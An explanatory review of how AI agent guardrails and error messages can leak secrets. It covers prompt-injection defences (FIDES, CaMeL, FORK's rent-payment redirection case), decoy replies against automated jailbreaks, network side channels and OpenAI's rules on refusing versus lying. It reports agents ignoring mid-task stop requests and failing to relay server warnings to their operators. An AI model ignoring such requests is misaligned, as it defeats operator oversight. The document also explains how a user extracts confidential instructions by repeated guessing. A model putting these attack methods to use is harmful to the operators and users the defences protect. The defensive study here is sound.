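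Hiding data from the main model also makes the agent less capable. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, an ordinary agent completed 75.0% of the office tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks, while FIDES completed 63.5% and 63.8%. The loss may be smaller with current models, since FIDES with policy checks completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 and 41% with GPT-4o. In these tests, FIDES hid data because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential, so the results show how much capability the agent loses but not how well hiding data protects secrets.

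### What information-flow designs leave open

Errors and blocks can leak information even in systems that track data carefully, such as CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request, and a separate model without tools reads untrusted data. The system keeps labels on the data as it moves through the program and checks each tool call against a policy before running it.

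Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, identify two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. First, when the program skips a step because of a secret, the skip can reveal information, but CaMeL adds no label for a skipped step. Second, a secret can affect whether the policy blocks an attempt, and CaMeL's labels don't cover the ordinary retry loop that runs its program. One block would leak at most one bit, which most designs of this kind accept, but retries let the leaks accumulate, much as they do in the programs that Askarov and colleagues studied, where a secret determined when the program stopped. CaMeL's creators offer no proof that would rule out such gaps, and Garby and colleagues report that the creators call formal verification a "crucial direction" for further work.

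An exception, the signal a program raises when a step fails, causes a similar leak if it occurs only when a secret meets some condition. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list exceptions among CaMeL's remaining side channels, along with timing and the number of times a loop repeats. They propose returning successes and failures in the same structure and having the same code process both in the same time. The paper is weak evidence about CaMeL because it is a company's set of proposals, includes no test of this fix, and confuses the CaMeL paper with an unrelated one in its reference list. However, the point about exceptions follows from the older theory.

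Costa and colleagues accept a leak of this kind in FIDES. Their guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers the data that the agent sends but not its decision to send it. FIDES can stop an agent from copying a diagnosis into an outgoing message, but not from sending a harmless message only when there is a diagnosis. They acknowledge that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may infer limited information from it, and they place timing and packet length outside their model. They considered noninterference, which would also cover the agent's decisions, but judged it too restrictive because once the agent had called any tool that might read secret data, it could hardly call another tool with publicly visible effects.

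Designers also disagree about whether to tell the model that the policy has blocked a tool call. FIDES does, so that the model can recover and continue with the task. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and it never sees the results, the failures or whether its plan passed the policy check. An attacker therefore can't use a series of rejections to steer the model towards a plan that passes.

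SPA reduced the success rate of one standard attack on AgentDojo to zero, but it completed only 29.0% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 53.0% with information-flow control switched off. Girrens and Wang attribute most of this drop to a rule that untrusted data must not drive sensitive actions. Both figures come from a planner that sees no errors, so the drop doesn't measure how withholding them affects task completion. *APPA* (2026) describes a compromise in which the software responds to a violation by guiding the agent towards a permitted way to continue, instead of ending the task.

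Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor lets the agent see a denial but restricts what it can do next. It records each denied call and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by the denial. If the agent tries to read a protected file and then to send an email, the monitor blocks the email even though it contains no data from the file. This worked in the one scenario of this type that Chinaei tested. The monitor can't determine whether the denial influenced the email, and Chinaei expects false alarms. In the staff example, the monitor would probably block an honest attempt to email the personnel department for help after a denial.

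All of these designs treat the user as trusted and mainly defend against outsiders who plant text where the agent will read it. FIDES, for example, normally checks its policies before tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. However, Costa and colleagues note that an operator can check replies as well. The staff assistant would need that check, because the employee who reads the reply is the potential attacker.

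### Why agents need informative errors

Agents make mistakes that a clear error message can help them correct, so the designers of the Model Context Protocol changed its error rules. The proposal for the change predicted that more agents would finish their tasks, with fewer retries and less need for users to step in. It supported this prediction with an example rather than a measurement.

The error text matters more because MCP results contain so little else. According to *The MCP Failure Gap* (2026), a blog post about Mehan's study of MCP failures, the standard has no error codes for tool results and no field to show whether a retry is safe. A server could advise on the next step without giving the cause, but the advice may reveal it anyway. For example, "try again in five minutes" suggests an outage, and "do not retry" suggests a denial.

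In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well agents recover from faulty tool calls. They inserted a mistake into the next call of partly completed tasks and checked whether the agent still finished. The mistake was a wrong tool, an empty parameter, a wrong parameter name or a wrong parameter value. GPT-4o's completion rate fell by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the mistake, while the smaller InternLM2.5 7B's fell by as much as 23.3 points.

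The type of mistake mattered a great deal for some models. Qwen2.5 72B lost 0.2 points when a parameter was empty and 13.0 when it had the wrong value. This could be partly because a tool will usually reject an empty parameter but may accept a wrong value and return a plausible result. Xiong and colleagues observed that agents tended to treat such results as correct and continue. The experiment suggests that agents benefit when a tool reports that something has failed. It did not compare detailed errors with vague ones, and all of the models are now old, so it can't show how much a generic message would reduce a current agent's performance.

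A clear message can also persuade an agent to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested a notice, shown to anyone who connects to a server, that prohibits automated access and asks AI agents to disconnect and report the notice to their operator. The agents had working credentials and a harmless task, checking free disk space. In a small pilot in June 2026, all 12 attempts by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Code ended with the agent withdrawing. Without the notice, the two OpenAI models always completed the task.

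A larger test gave a less favourable result. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each withdrew in all 20 trials, but GPT-4o withdrew in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Together, the four models withdrew in 82.5% of trials. In the pilot, GPT-4o usually continued if its instructions stated that the server's owner had authorized the check, and continuing may well have been the right decision.

Requests to stop in the middle of a task worked less well. Two OpenAI models ignored all 40 such requests, although Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed 16 of 20 in a later test. Munirathinam also tested software that ended the agent's run as soon as a stop request appeared in a tool's output. The software stopped all 120 runs, while agents left to decide for themselves stopped in 28 of 120 runs of the same task. Munirathinam stresses that the notice is a request for cooperation, not a security boundary. The experiment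 compared the notice with no notice, so it doesn't show that agents would have behaved worse after a generic denial.

### Errors that are informative and safe

Many useful errors can be specific because they reveal nothing the user doesn't already know. If an employee asks for sick leave on February 31st, the server can reject the date and explain why, provided it does so before looking at any record, so that the error depends only on the request. Simulatable auditing follows the same principle, since the asker could predict every denial.

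Permission errors can be informative in the same way. The staff assistant could tell every employee who isn't the colleague's manager that "only managers can see sick-leave records". This gives a reason and stops the agent from trying again, but reveals nothing about the colleague as long as the reply is the same whether or not a record exists. Munirathinam's notice also reveals nothing about the data, because the server shows it to everyone before the agent looks at any. It does disclose any reason the server's owner includes, such as that the server is a production system.

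The current MCP specification allows this. It recommends that the agent's software pass tool errors to the model, but requires servers to enforce access controls and sanitize their outputs. A server can therefore return a helpful error without including the true cause. MCP also allows a server to list only the tools the caller has permission to use. The assistant could then omit the sick-leave tool whenever the user isn't a manager, so the model wouldn't request a record it couldn't get.

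A handle is an identifier that lets an agent return to something it created earlier. When a handle expires, a server can safely tell its owner that it has expired and tell everyone else that it is unknown. This distinction matters more if handles are easy to guess. Anthropic found that Claude retrieved information more precisely when tools replaced long random identifiers with meaningful names or simple numbers, but an outsider can guess those much more easily.

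Sorting errors this way takes more work than sending one message for everything, and a developer may misjudge what a user already knows. For example, "No employee with that name" could confirm that somebody has left the company, even though it looks like a harmless spelling correction. A generic reply is probably the better default, with exceptions for errors that depend only on the request and the user's own role.

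### What can still vary

Some operators will give the model the real cause of an error so that it can recover, but tell it to give users only the generic reply. The model may then reword that reply in a way that reflects the cause. The software could send the generic reply itself, in fixed wording, but the agent's next action might still reveal the cause, for instance if it retries only after an outage. Many interfaces show the agent's actions, and even if they don't, the user may notice the delay caused by a retry.

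Other parts of the system may also respond in recognizable ways. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) found that outside observers could usually tell a guardrail's block from a model's refusal.

Response times can differ even when nothing else does, as the Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS showed. Tallam and Miller recommend making each sensitive operation take as long as its slowest case. If the slowest case were a database timing out after 30 seconds, users would have to wait that long every time. Checking permission first avoids most of the problem, because the software denies every unauthorized request at the same point and doesn't need to delay the denial to match a slow failure. Tallam and Miller also suggest adding random variation to timers, but an attacker who can repeat a request can average out the variation.

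People watching the network may also learn something, because encryption hides the words that pass between a user and a language model but not the size or timing of the packets that carry them. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstracts of three papers on this problem. One of them, *Whisper Leak*, inferred the topics of encrypted conversations with 28 models. For many of the models, every conversation it flagged as being about a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, was about that topic, though it found only 5 to 20% of such conversations. Random padding, grouping words together and inserting extra packets each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

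The other two papers concern methods that make models faster. With speculative decoding, a system guesses several words ahead and then checks the guesses, so text that is easy to predict arrives in larger groups. From this pattern, researchers could identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Their accuracy was over 75% for each of four speculative decoding methods, compared with 2% for random guessing. When they made the model's output more random, accuracy fell to 24% for one method but stayed at 99.6% for another. In the remaining paper, researchers used timing alone to distinguish between specific messages sent to either ChatGPT or Claude, or to infer the user's language.

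These attacks let a network observer learn about a user. They don't show that the employee in the staff example, who is a user, could read a colleague's record from packet sizes. But the operator may also want to hide from the network which requests succeeded, and uniform wording alone can't do that, because a one-sentence denial will generally produce much less traffic than a long answer.

Shared computing resources can also leak information. Many providers store, or cache, the processed form of prompts they expect to reuse, so a request that matches a stored prompt may finish sooner. *PolicySniff* (2026) cites earlier attacks that used the timing of shared caches to infer confidential prompts. It also reports that a program sharing a graphics processor with an agent can time its own computations to infer which policy the agent is following, without seeing the agent's responses.

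### Costs to developers and users

Generic errors make faults harder to diagnose. A manager whose new role isn't yet recorded in the permission system will get the same reply as a stranger, and may reasonably conclude that the assistant is broken. GitHub users have a similar problem when an expired credential produces "not found". If the error includes a reference number, the help desk can find the cause quickly, but the manager still has to contact the help desk, and the operator has to pay its staff.

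Developers can still learn from the errors if the private log is detailed enough. Anthropic recommends analysing tool errors because many rejected parameters may mean that a tool's description is unclear. An operator can do this without showing the errors to users. This is harder for a developer who builds on somebody else's tool server and has no access to its log.

A model that isn't given the cause of a failure may also make one up. If an employee lacks a permission but the assistant reports that the personnel system is down, the employee may waste a day waiting for it to recover. The operator can reduce this risk by having the software display the generic reply directly, though this makes the conversation less natural.

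Sometimes a user is owed a reason when a request fails. An employee who asks for their own sick-leave record and gets "I can't complete that request" needs to know whether the company has lost the record, is refusing to release it or has made a mistake. Since the record is about the person asking, the operator can confirm the employee's identity and give the real reason. Relying on the model to pass the reason on would be unwise, because in Munirathinam's larger test, servers attached a mild warning to 100 connections and no agent mentioned it to its operator.

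The hardest cases are those where the reason for a refusal concerns someone else. Suppose the company withholds part of an employee's file because it contains a complaint from a colleague who asked to remain anonymous. The employee may have a strong claim to an explanation, but even "we are protecting another person" reveals that someone else is involved. A human reviewer could check that the decision was fair and tell the employee so, but could not give the full reason without revealing what the generic reply conceals.

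## Silent, explanatory and misleading refusals compared

A generic reply hides the cause of a failure from attackers, but also from honest users and their agents. Man and colleagues measured how much a more informative message helps each side. They built a guardrail called FORK, which learns both what to block and how to explain its blocks, and tested it against an attacker who reads every explanation. The information at risk in these experiments is the guardrail's rule, not a stored secret such as a password. The researchers counted how often the attacker got a harmful action to take effect, so their results don't show how much information each message leaked.

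### Three messages about a rent payment

In the main example, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The real notice raises the rent from €1,100 to €1,200, but an attacker has added text that redirects the payment to another account. The agent prepares a change with the correct new amount and the attacker's account. The guardrail has to block this change, even though the user asked for the amount to be updated.

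| Message after the block | What the agent does next | What the attacker does next |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: the request can't go through as it stands | Gives up on the rent increase | Learns only that the guardrail blocked the change |
| Explanatory: the new account appears only in the notice, and a payee must appear in at least two records | Looks for a second record | Forges a second record, and the payment goes through |
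| FORK: the last rent payment was €1,100 to the usual account, and the user asked to change the amount, not the payee | Corrects the amount and keeps the payee | Gets no condition that a false claim could meet |

FORK's message is about as specific as the explanation in the second row, but it is less useful to the attacker. The explanation sets a condition that the attacker can meet by inventing a record, whereas FORK's message refers to the user's original request, which the attacker can't change.

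The table is an illustration, but Man and colleagues also ran this scenario five times with each of two guardrails, FORK and one that returns a fixed message. Both blocked a payment change in every run. The agent never completed the rent increase with the fixed message, but did in four of the five runs with FORK. In one of those four, the attacker's text had misled the agent into changing a Spotify subscription, and FORK's message identified which payment was the rent. The researchers chose this scenario to show how recovery works, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

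FORK depends on information that the attacker can't alter. The attacker can rewrite what the agent reads, but the guardrail receives a protected copy of the original request, and only that copy and the operator's settings can authorize a new action. In another scenario, a user asked about flights and car hire, and the attacker added a request for a calendar event. FORK blocked the event and explained that the user had asked only for travel information. The attacker then presented the event as a fresh request. FORK blocked it again because the protected copy had not changed, so the attacker couldn't use the rule even though it had more or less learned it by then.

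### How FORK learns what to block and what to write

FORK's rules are short passages of ordinary English that a language model reads before each decision. Decision rules cover what to block, and message rules cover what to write afterwards. One decision rule is to keep blocking an outcome the guardrail has already rejected, even if the agent tries to reach it through another tool or in smaller pieces. Another is to reject only the unauthorized part of a call, so that the agent can resubmit the rest. The guardrail decides what to block before it writes the message, so the message rules can't affect that decision.

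A few instructions stay fixed throughout training: a message must point to a problem that others can check, must not reveal how the guardrail detected it, and must not suggest a way forward that an attacker could take simply by making a claim.

Man and colleagues trained FORK on 65 pairs of tasks. Each pair has an honest task and a harmful goal in the same simulated setting, with the same tools. Changing a scheduled payment might serve either, so the guardrail can't do well just by treating payment changes as suspicious.

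The attacker gets five attempts at each harmful goal and carries notes from one attempt to the next, including every message it has read. Ordinary software then checks what changed in the simulated setting, since an agent or an attacker might falsely report success. If the harmful goal succeeds after a block, another model looks for the decision or message responsible and revises the rule behind it. If the honest task succeeds after a block, the message was probably useful. If the guardrail blocks the honest task, a decision rule was too strict.

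The attacker also improves its tactics, using only what a real attacker could see. The two sides took turns for four rounds each. FORK trained against a mixture of older and newer attackers, because a fix for the newest one can reopen an old weakness. Separate runs without an attacker kept it from learning to block everything. On the training pairs, average attack success fell from 51.0% to 32.7% over the first two rounds of guardrail updates and then stopped improving, so the researchers kept the second-round version.

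### What untrained explanations cost

The main test, FORK-World, uses simulated tasks in which the attacker adapts to every message. The table covers its 474 scenarios in which the user is honest. Qwen3-Next-80B is the agent, and the smaller Qwen3-32B is the guardrail.

| Guardrail | Attack success | Honest tasks completed under attack | Honest tasks completed with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
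| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed message, no learned rules | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanations, no learned rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| FORK, with learned rules | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

Each scenario had five attempts and a single success was enough, so these rates are higher than they would be for one attempt.

Explanations without learned rules helped the attacker much more than the user. Attack success rose by 9.0 percentage points (about 43 scenarios), more than chance would easily produce. Completion of honest tasks under attack rose by only 1.5 points (about seven scenarios), which could well be noise. The guardrail that wrote these explanations already had the fixed instructions about what not to reveal, so careful instructions were not enough for this model.

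Part of the increase may have come from the agent using the explanations to adjust blocked calls until they passed, rather than from the attacker reading them. Man and colleagues also ran these guardrails on AgentDojo, where the attacks are written in advance and don't adapt to the messages. Attack success there was still higher with untrained explanations (2.7%) than with a fixed message (1.2%).

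The smaller increase on AgentDojo suggests that the attacker's access to the messages matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because AgentDojo's attacks are also different and much weaker. They succeeded only 32.7% of the time against this agent with no guardrail. A direct test would rerun FORK-World with the messages hidden from the attacker but not from the agent. The researchers did hide them from the attacker during training, but the resulting guardrail was no safer than one with untrained explanations. Attacks succeeded 39.5% of the time when the test attacker could read the guardrail's messages.

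### What learned messages added

FORK nearly matched the fixed message on attack success, and the agent completed 9.8 points more of the honest tasks under attack. But FORK also used learned decision rules, which may explain some of that gain. Man and colleagues separated the effect of the rules from that of the message in a second experiment, with the same agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail. They also measured the recovery rate, which is the share of attempts that were attacked and blocked at least once where the agent still completed the honest task.

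| Guardrail | Attack success | Honest tasks completed under attack | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message, no learned rules | 22.8% | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| Fixed message, learned decisions | 22.6% | 60.1% | 58.1% |
| Learned messages and decisions | 22.1% | 86.1% | 79.2% |

The last two rows use the same decision rules and differ only in the message. Learned messages raised completion by 26 points and recovery by 21 without raising attack success. The agent also needed 19.0 tool calls per completed task instead of 25.8. This is the clearest evidence so far that a block can be informative without helping an attacker.

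In the second row, recovery rose even though completion fell. Recovery counts only attempts that were blocked, while completion needs only one success in five attempts. The researchers attribute the fall in completion to the fixed message, which gave the agent nothing specific to repair. The experiment didn't include untrained explanations, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model could write safe ones without training.

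FORK cut attack success on FORK-World from 78.4% to 14.1%, averaged over three agents with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail. The best competing defense, which returns its analysis of each blocked call to the agent, lowered it to 55.0%. FORK did less well when the user was the attacker and there was no trusted request to consult. Between 23.5% and 34.6% of those attacks succeeded, depending on the agent. The nosy employee in the staff example is this kind of attacker.

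Man and colleagues trained each version of FORK only once, so luck in training could explain some of the differences between versions. It can't explain the gap between fixed messages and untrained explanations, because neither of those guardrails was trained. GLM-5 was the only attacker model used in FORK-World. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with time to practise against the finished guardrail might find other weaknesses. They also left out attacks through compromised tools.

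A message that is safe by this measure could still reveal a record. FORK's message about the Spotify mix-up included the amount of the user's rent and the landlord's account number. The attacker had already seen both in an earlier tool result, so the message disclosed nothing new. If the details had been new, the test would have counted the disclosure only if it led to a harmful action. An operator who adopted FORK's approach for staff records would need to test separately for what its messages reveal about people.

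### Replies that only look like success

Fixed messages and careful explanations both show the attacker that a request was blocked. In *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) propose hiding this by answering detected attacks with harmless text that looks like what the attacker wanted. The method targets automated attacks, in which one model writes the requests, another, called the judge, decides which replies show success, and a person then checks a few of the most promising results.

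Their model starts with ordinary blocking. It takes the worst case for the defender, in which every request would produce harmful output if nothing stopped it. Let p be the chance that an attempt gets past the guardrail and the judge recognizes it as a success. After N independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the guardrail misses 5% of harmful replies and the judge overlooks 3% of real successes, the attacker's chance of success on each attempt, p, is 0.0485. The attacker then has a 99% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

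Soosahabi and Namsani describe refusals as useful feedback for the attacker's search, but this formula leaves out anything the attacker learns from them. It assumes only that the judge never mistakes a refusal for a success. An imperfect guardrail will eventually fail if the attacker makes enough attempts and can recognize and discard the unsuccessful ones.

Misleading replies, or decoys, make the failures harder to recognize. Let f be the chance that the guardrail catches an attempt and the judge then mistakes the decoy for a success. A share f/(p + f) of the apparent successes are now decoys. If a person can check only K of them, the attacker's chance of finding a real one is at most

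1 − [f / (p + f)]^K

This limit doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With the same error rates as before and a judge that accepts 71% of decoys, only 6.7% of apparent successes are real. The attacker's chance of finding a real success is therefore at most 6.7% with one check and 29% with five. The limit covers only one cycle of the attack, and an attacker who runs more cycles can make more checks.

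The researchers built each decoy from a friendly opening, a harmless passage based on the shuffled words of a harmful request, and a follow-up question. They tested decoys for 500 harmful requests from a public collection on six automated judges. On average, the judges accepted between 43% and 98% of the decoys as successes.

A further test ran three published attack programs against two models, with 50 harmful goals for each pairing of program and model. The attacks produced harmful output in 41 of 300 runs when the guardrail blocked harmful replies, and in 1 of 300 when it sent decoys instead.

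Much of this protection arose because the attack programs end a run as soon as the judge reports success, and 207 of the 300 runs ended on a decoy. One program, GPTFuzz, stopped after an average of six or seven attempts with decoys, compared with 34 to 38 with blocking. An attacker who found that the output was useless could start again, so the decoys may have only delayed some of these attacks.

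### Attackers who expect decoys

Soosahabi and Namsani also tested an attacker who knew about the defence. They changed the judge in another program, PAIR, so that it gave low scores to cooperative replies with no usable content, and required two of three repeated replies to pass. The program reported 37 successes in 50 runs, but 35 were decoys and two were real. The same attacker had five real successes against ordinary blocking. Decoys still wasted much of the attacker's effort, but the difference between two and five real successes could be due to chance.

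A stricter judge also rejects more real successes, which limits this approach. The researchers combined all six judges and varied how many had to agree. The strictest combination accepted 8% of decoys but missed 18% of real successes. With this combination, if the guardrail misses 5% of harmful replies, the limit on the attacker's success rises to 35% with one check and 88% with five. Decoys therefore offer little protection against a patient attacker who can run a few careful checks in each cycle.

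Misleading refusals don't help against an attacker who can easily check every attempt, a case the researchers exclude from their model. The attacker in the rent example can see whether the money arrives, and someone who extracts a password can try to log in with it. The experiments instead involved harmful text, whose usefulness is a matter of judgment. Soosahabi and Namsani cite later work that used deception to protect an agent's harness, the instructions and software around its model, while largely preserving the agent's usefulness.

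An employee who asks about a colleague's sick leave usually can't check the answer, so a decoy might work. But a convincing decoy would have to be a false statement about the colleague, which carries the same risk to honest managers as any lying censor.

### Honest users who receive decoys

Every guardrail sometimes misclassifies an honest request as an attack. Decoys would reach the same honest users as blocks do, because the same classification triggers both. A user who gets a refusal knows that something went wrong and can rephrase the request or ask a person, but one who gets a decoy may spend time on it or believe it.

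Misleading replies could easily deceive more honest users than attackers. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a guardrail catches 95% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of honest requests. It would send about ten misleading replies to honest users for every one it sent to an attacker. Real rates vary widely, and Soosahabi and Namsani did not study the effect on honest users.

They suggest sending decoys only when the guardrail is confident, or in systems where no person reads the reply directly. They also accept that honest users sometimes need a clear refusal as a warning or an explanation. In a system without a human reader, however, another agent might treat the decoy as a genuine result and act on it.

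Decoys are also hard to write safely. When the researchers prompted a model without safety training to produce them, some of the results were actually harmful. They also doubt that developers should train general-purpose models to mislead, because this could make the models produce more false or confusing answers elsewhere. They prefer a separate small model that chooses between a refusal and a decoy.

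### OpenAI's rules on lying

A model's developer may have its own rules about misleading people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that by default they should not lie, either by making false statements or by leaving out something important. It also tells them to keep certain information private, including the full text of their instructions.

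These two aims can conflict, so OpenAI ranks the possible responses from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing confidential information. If a user asks whether the model's instructions contain a particular word, OpenAI marks the answer "No" as wrong and explains that "The assistant should refuse rather than lie."

By default, an OpenAI model should refuse a detected attack, not invent a reply. But developers can override the rule against lying with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company doesn't want its customers to know which model its chatbot is based on, and OpenAI treats "I'm not sure" as a correct reply from the chatbot. OpenAI adds that using a model's output to mislead people may break its separate usage policies.

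OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec covers the model, not the whole product. A separate guardrail that writes decoys, as in Soosahabi and Namsani's design, would therefore fall outside the Spec. Its rules restrict a model that decides on its own to mislead users more than they restrict an operator who builds a system to mislead them.

OpenAI also describes the Model Spec as partly a target that its current models don't fully meet. The company has revised it since October 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries mention no change to the rules on lying or confidentiality, but both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe.

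The Model Spec also discourages some silent behaviour. If a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the model should mention that it can't use miles before giving the distance in kilometres, because OpenAI considers it misleading to switch units without comment. In another example, a shop's assistant may tell customers that only staff in the store can approve refunds, but not that it has instructions to sound sympathetic. The developer has marked which instruction the assistant may share, which settles what is safe to explain without relying on the model's judgement.

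### Neither confirming nor denying

OpenAI tells its models not to confirm or deny that confidential instructions exist. In its example, the model has a strictly confidential instruction never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions include that word. The model should decline to answer. OpenAI points out that the refusal reveals nothing, because the model would have declined even if the word were not there. A simulatable auditor's denials are safe for the same reason.

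The method fails in OpenAI's next example, where the user asks whether the model recognizes a few words from the instruction. The model would normally answer such a question about unrelated words, so a refusal would confirm the guess. OpenAI notes that each refusal reveals only one bit, but that a determined user could reconstruct the whole instruction by guessing repeatedly. MiMo and DeepSeek later behaved similarly when they refused to copy some lists that contained a fragment of their secret code.

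OpenAI's solution is for the model to answer as though it had never seen the words. It should first reply vaguely about what they might mean and, if the user insists on a yes or no, answer "NO". OpenAI calls the vague reply a lie of omission and the "NO" a lie of commission. Each protects the secret only if the model responds the same way to wrong guesses.

A model can hide a correct guess without lying. It could decline every question about whether it recognizes some text, though people with innocent questions would also go unanswered. In a copying task, it could copy the user's text, as Gemini did. It needs to lie only when it has to state what it knows and a refusal would stand out.

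OpenAI's Model Spec limits such lies to information explicitly marked as confidential, although it isn't entirely consistent. One passage also allows them when a user is clearly trying to trick the model into revealing its instructions, while another rules them out for anything not marked. If a developer has banned the word "delve" without marking the ban as confidential, a user who asks whether the model may use the word should get a plain no.

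That honest default makes marked rules harder to hide. A model with no such rule would say it can use the word, and a model with an unmarked rule would say it can't. If a model declined to answer only when its rule was marked, declining would reveal the rule. A false "yes" would hide the rule only until the user noticed that the model never used the word.

FORK learned a narrower version of neither confirming nor denying. One of its message rules covers blocks that depend on a confidential list, such as an operator's approved payment destinations. The guardrail may state that the destination in the blocked call is not on the list. It must not name or count the approved destinations, or say whether any other destination is on the list, because enough denials would reveal its contents.

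This stops an attacker from learning the list just by asking about it. But an attacker who can make the agent attempt payments to one destination after another can still see which attempts the guardrail blocks, whatever the messages contain. Hiding the list from that attacker would require limiting the attempts or making the blocks independent of the list.

An operator can sometimes avoid the choice between refusing and lying by keeping the secret out of the model's input. An assistant that never received a colleague's sick-leave record can truthfully answer that it doesn't have that information.
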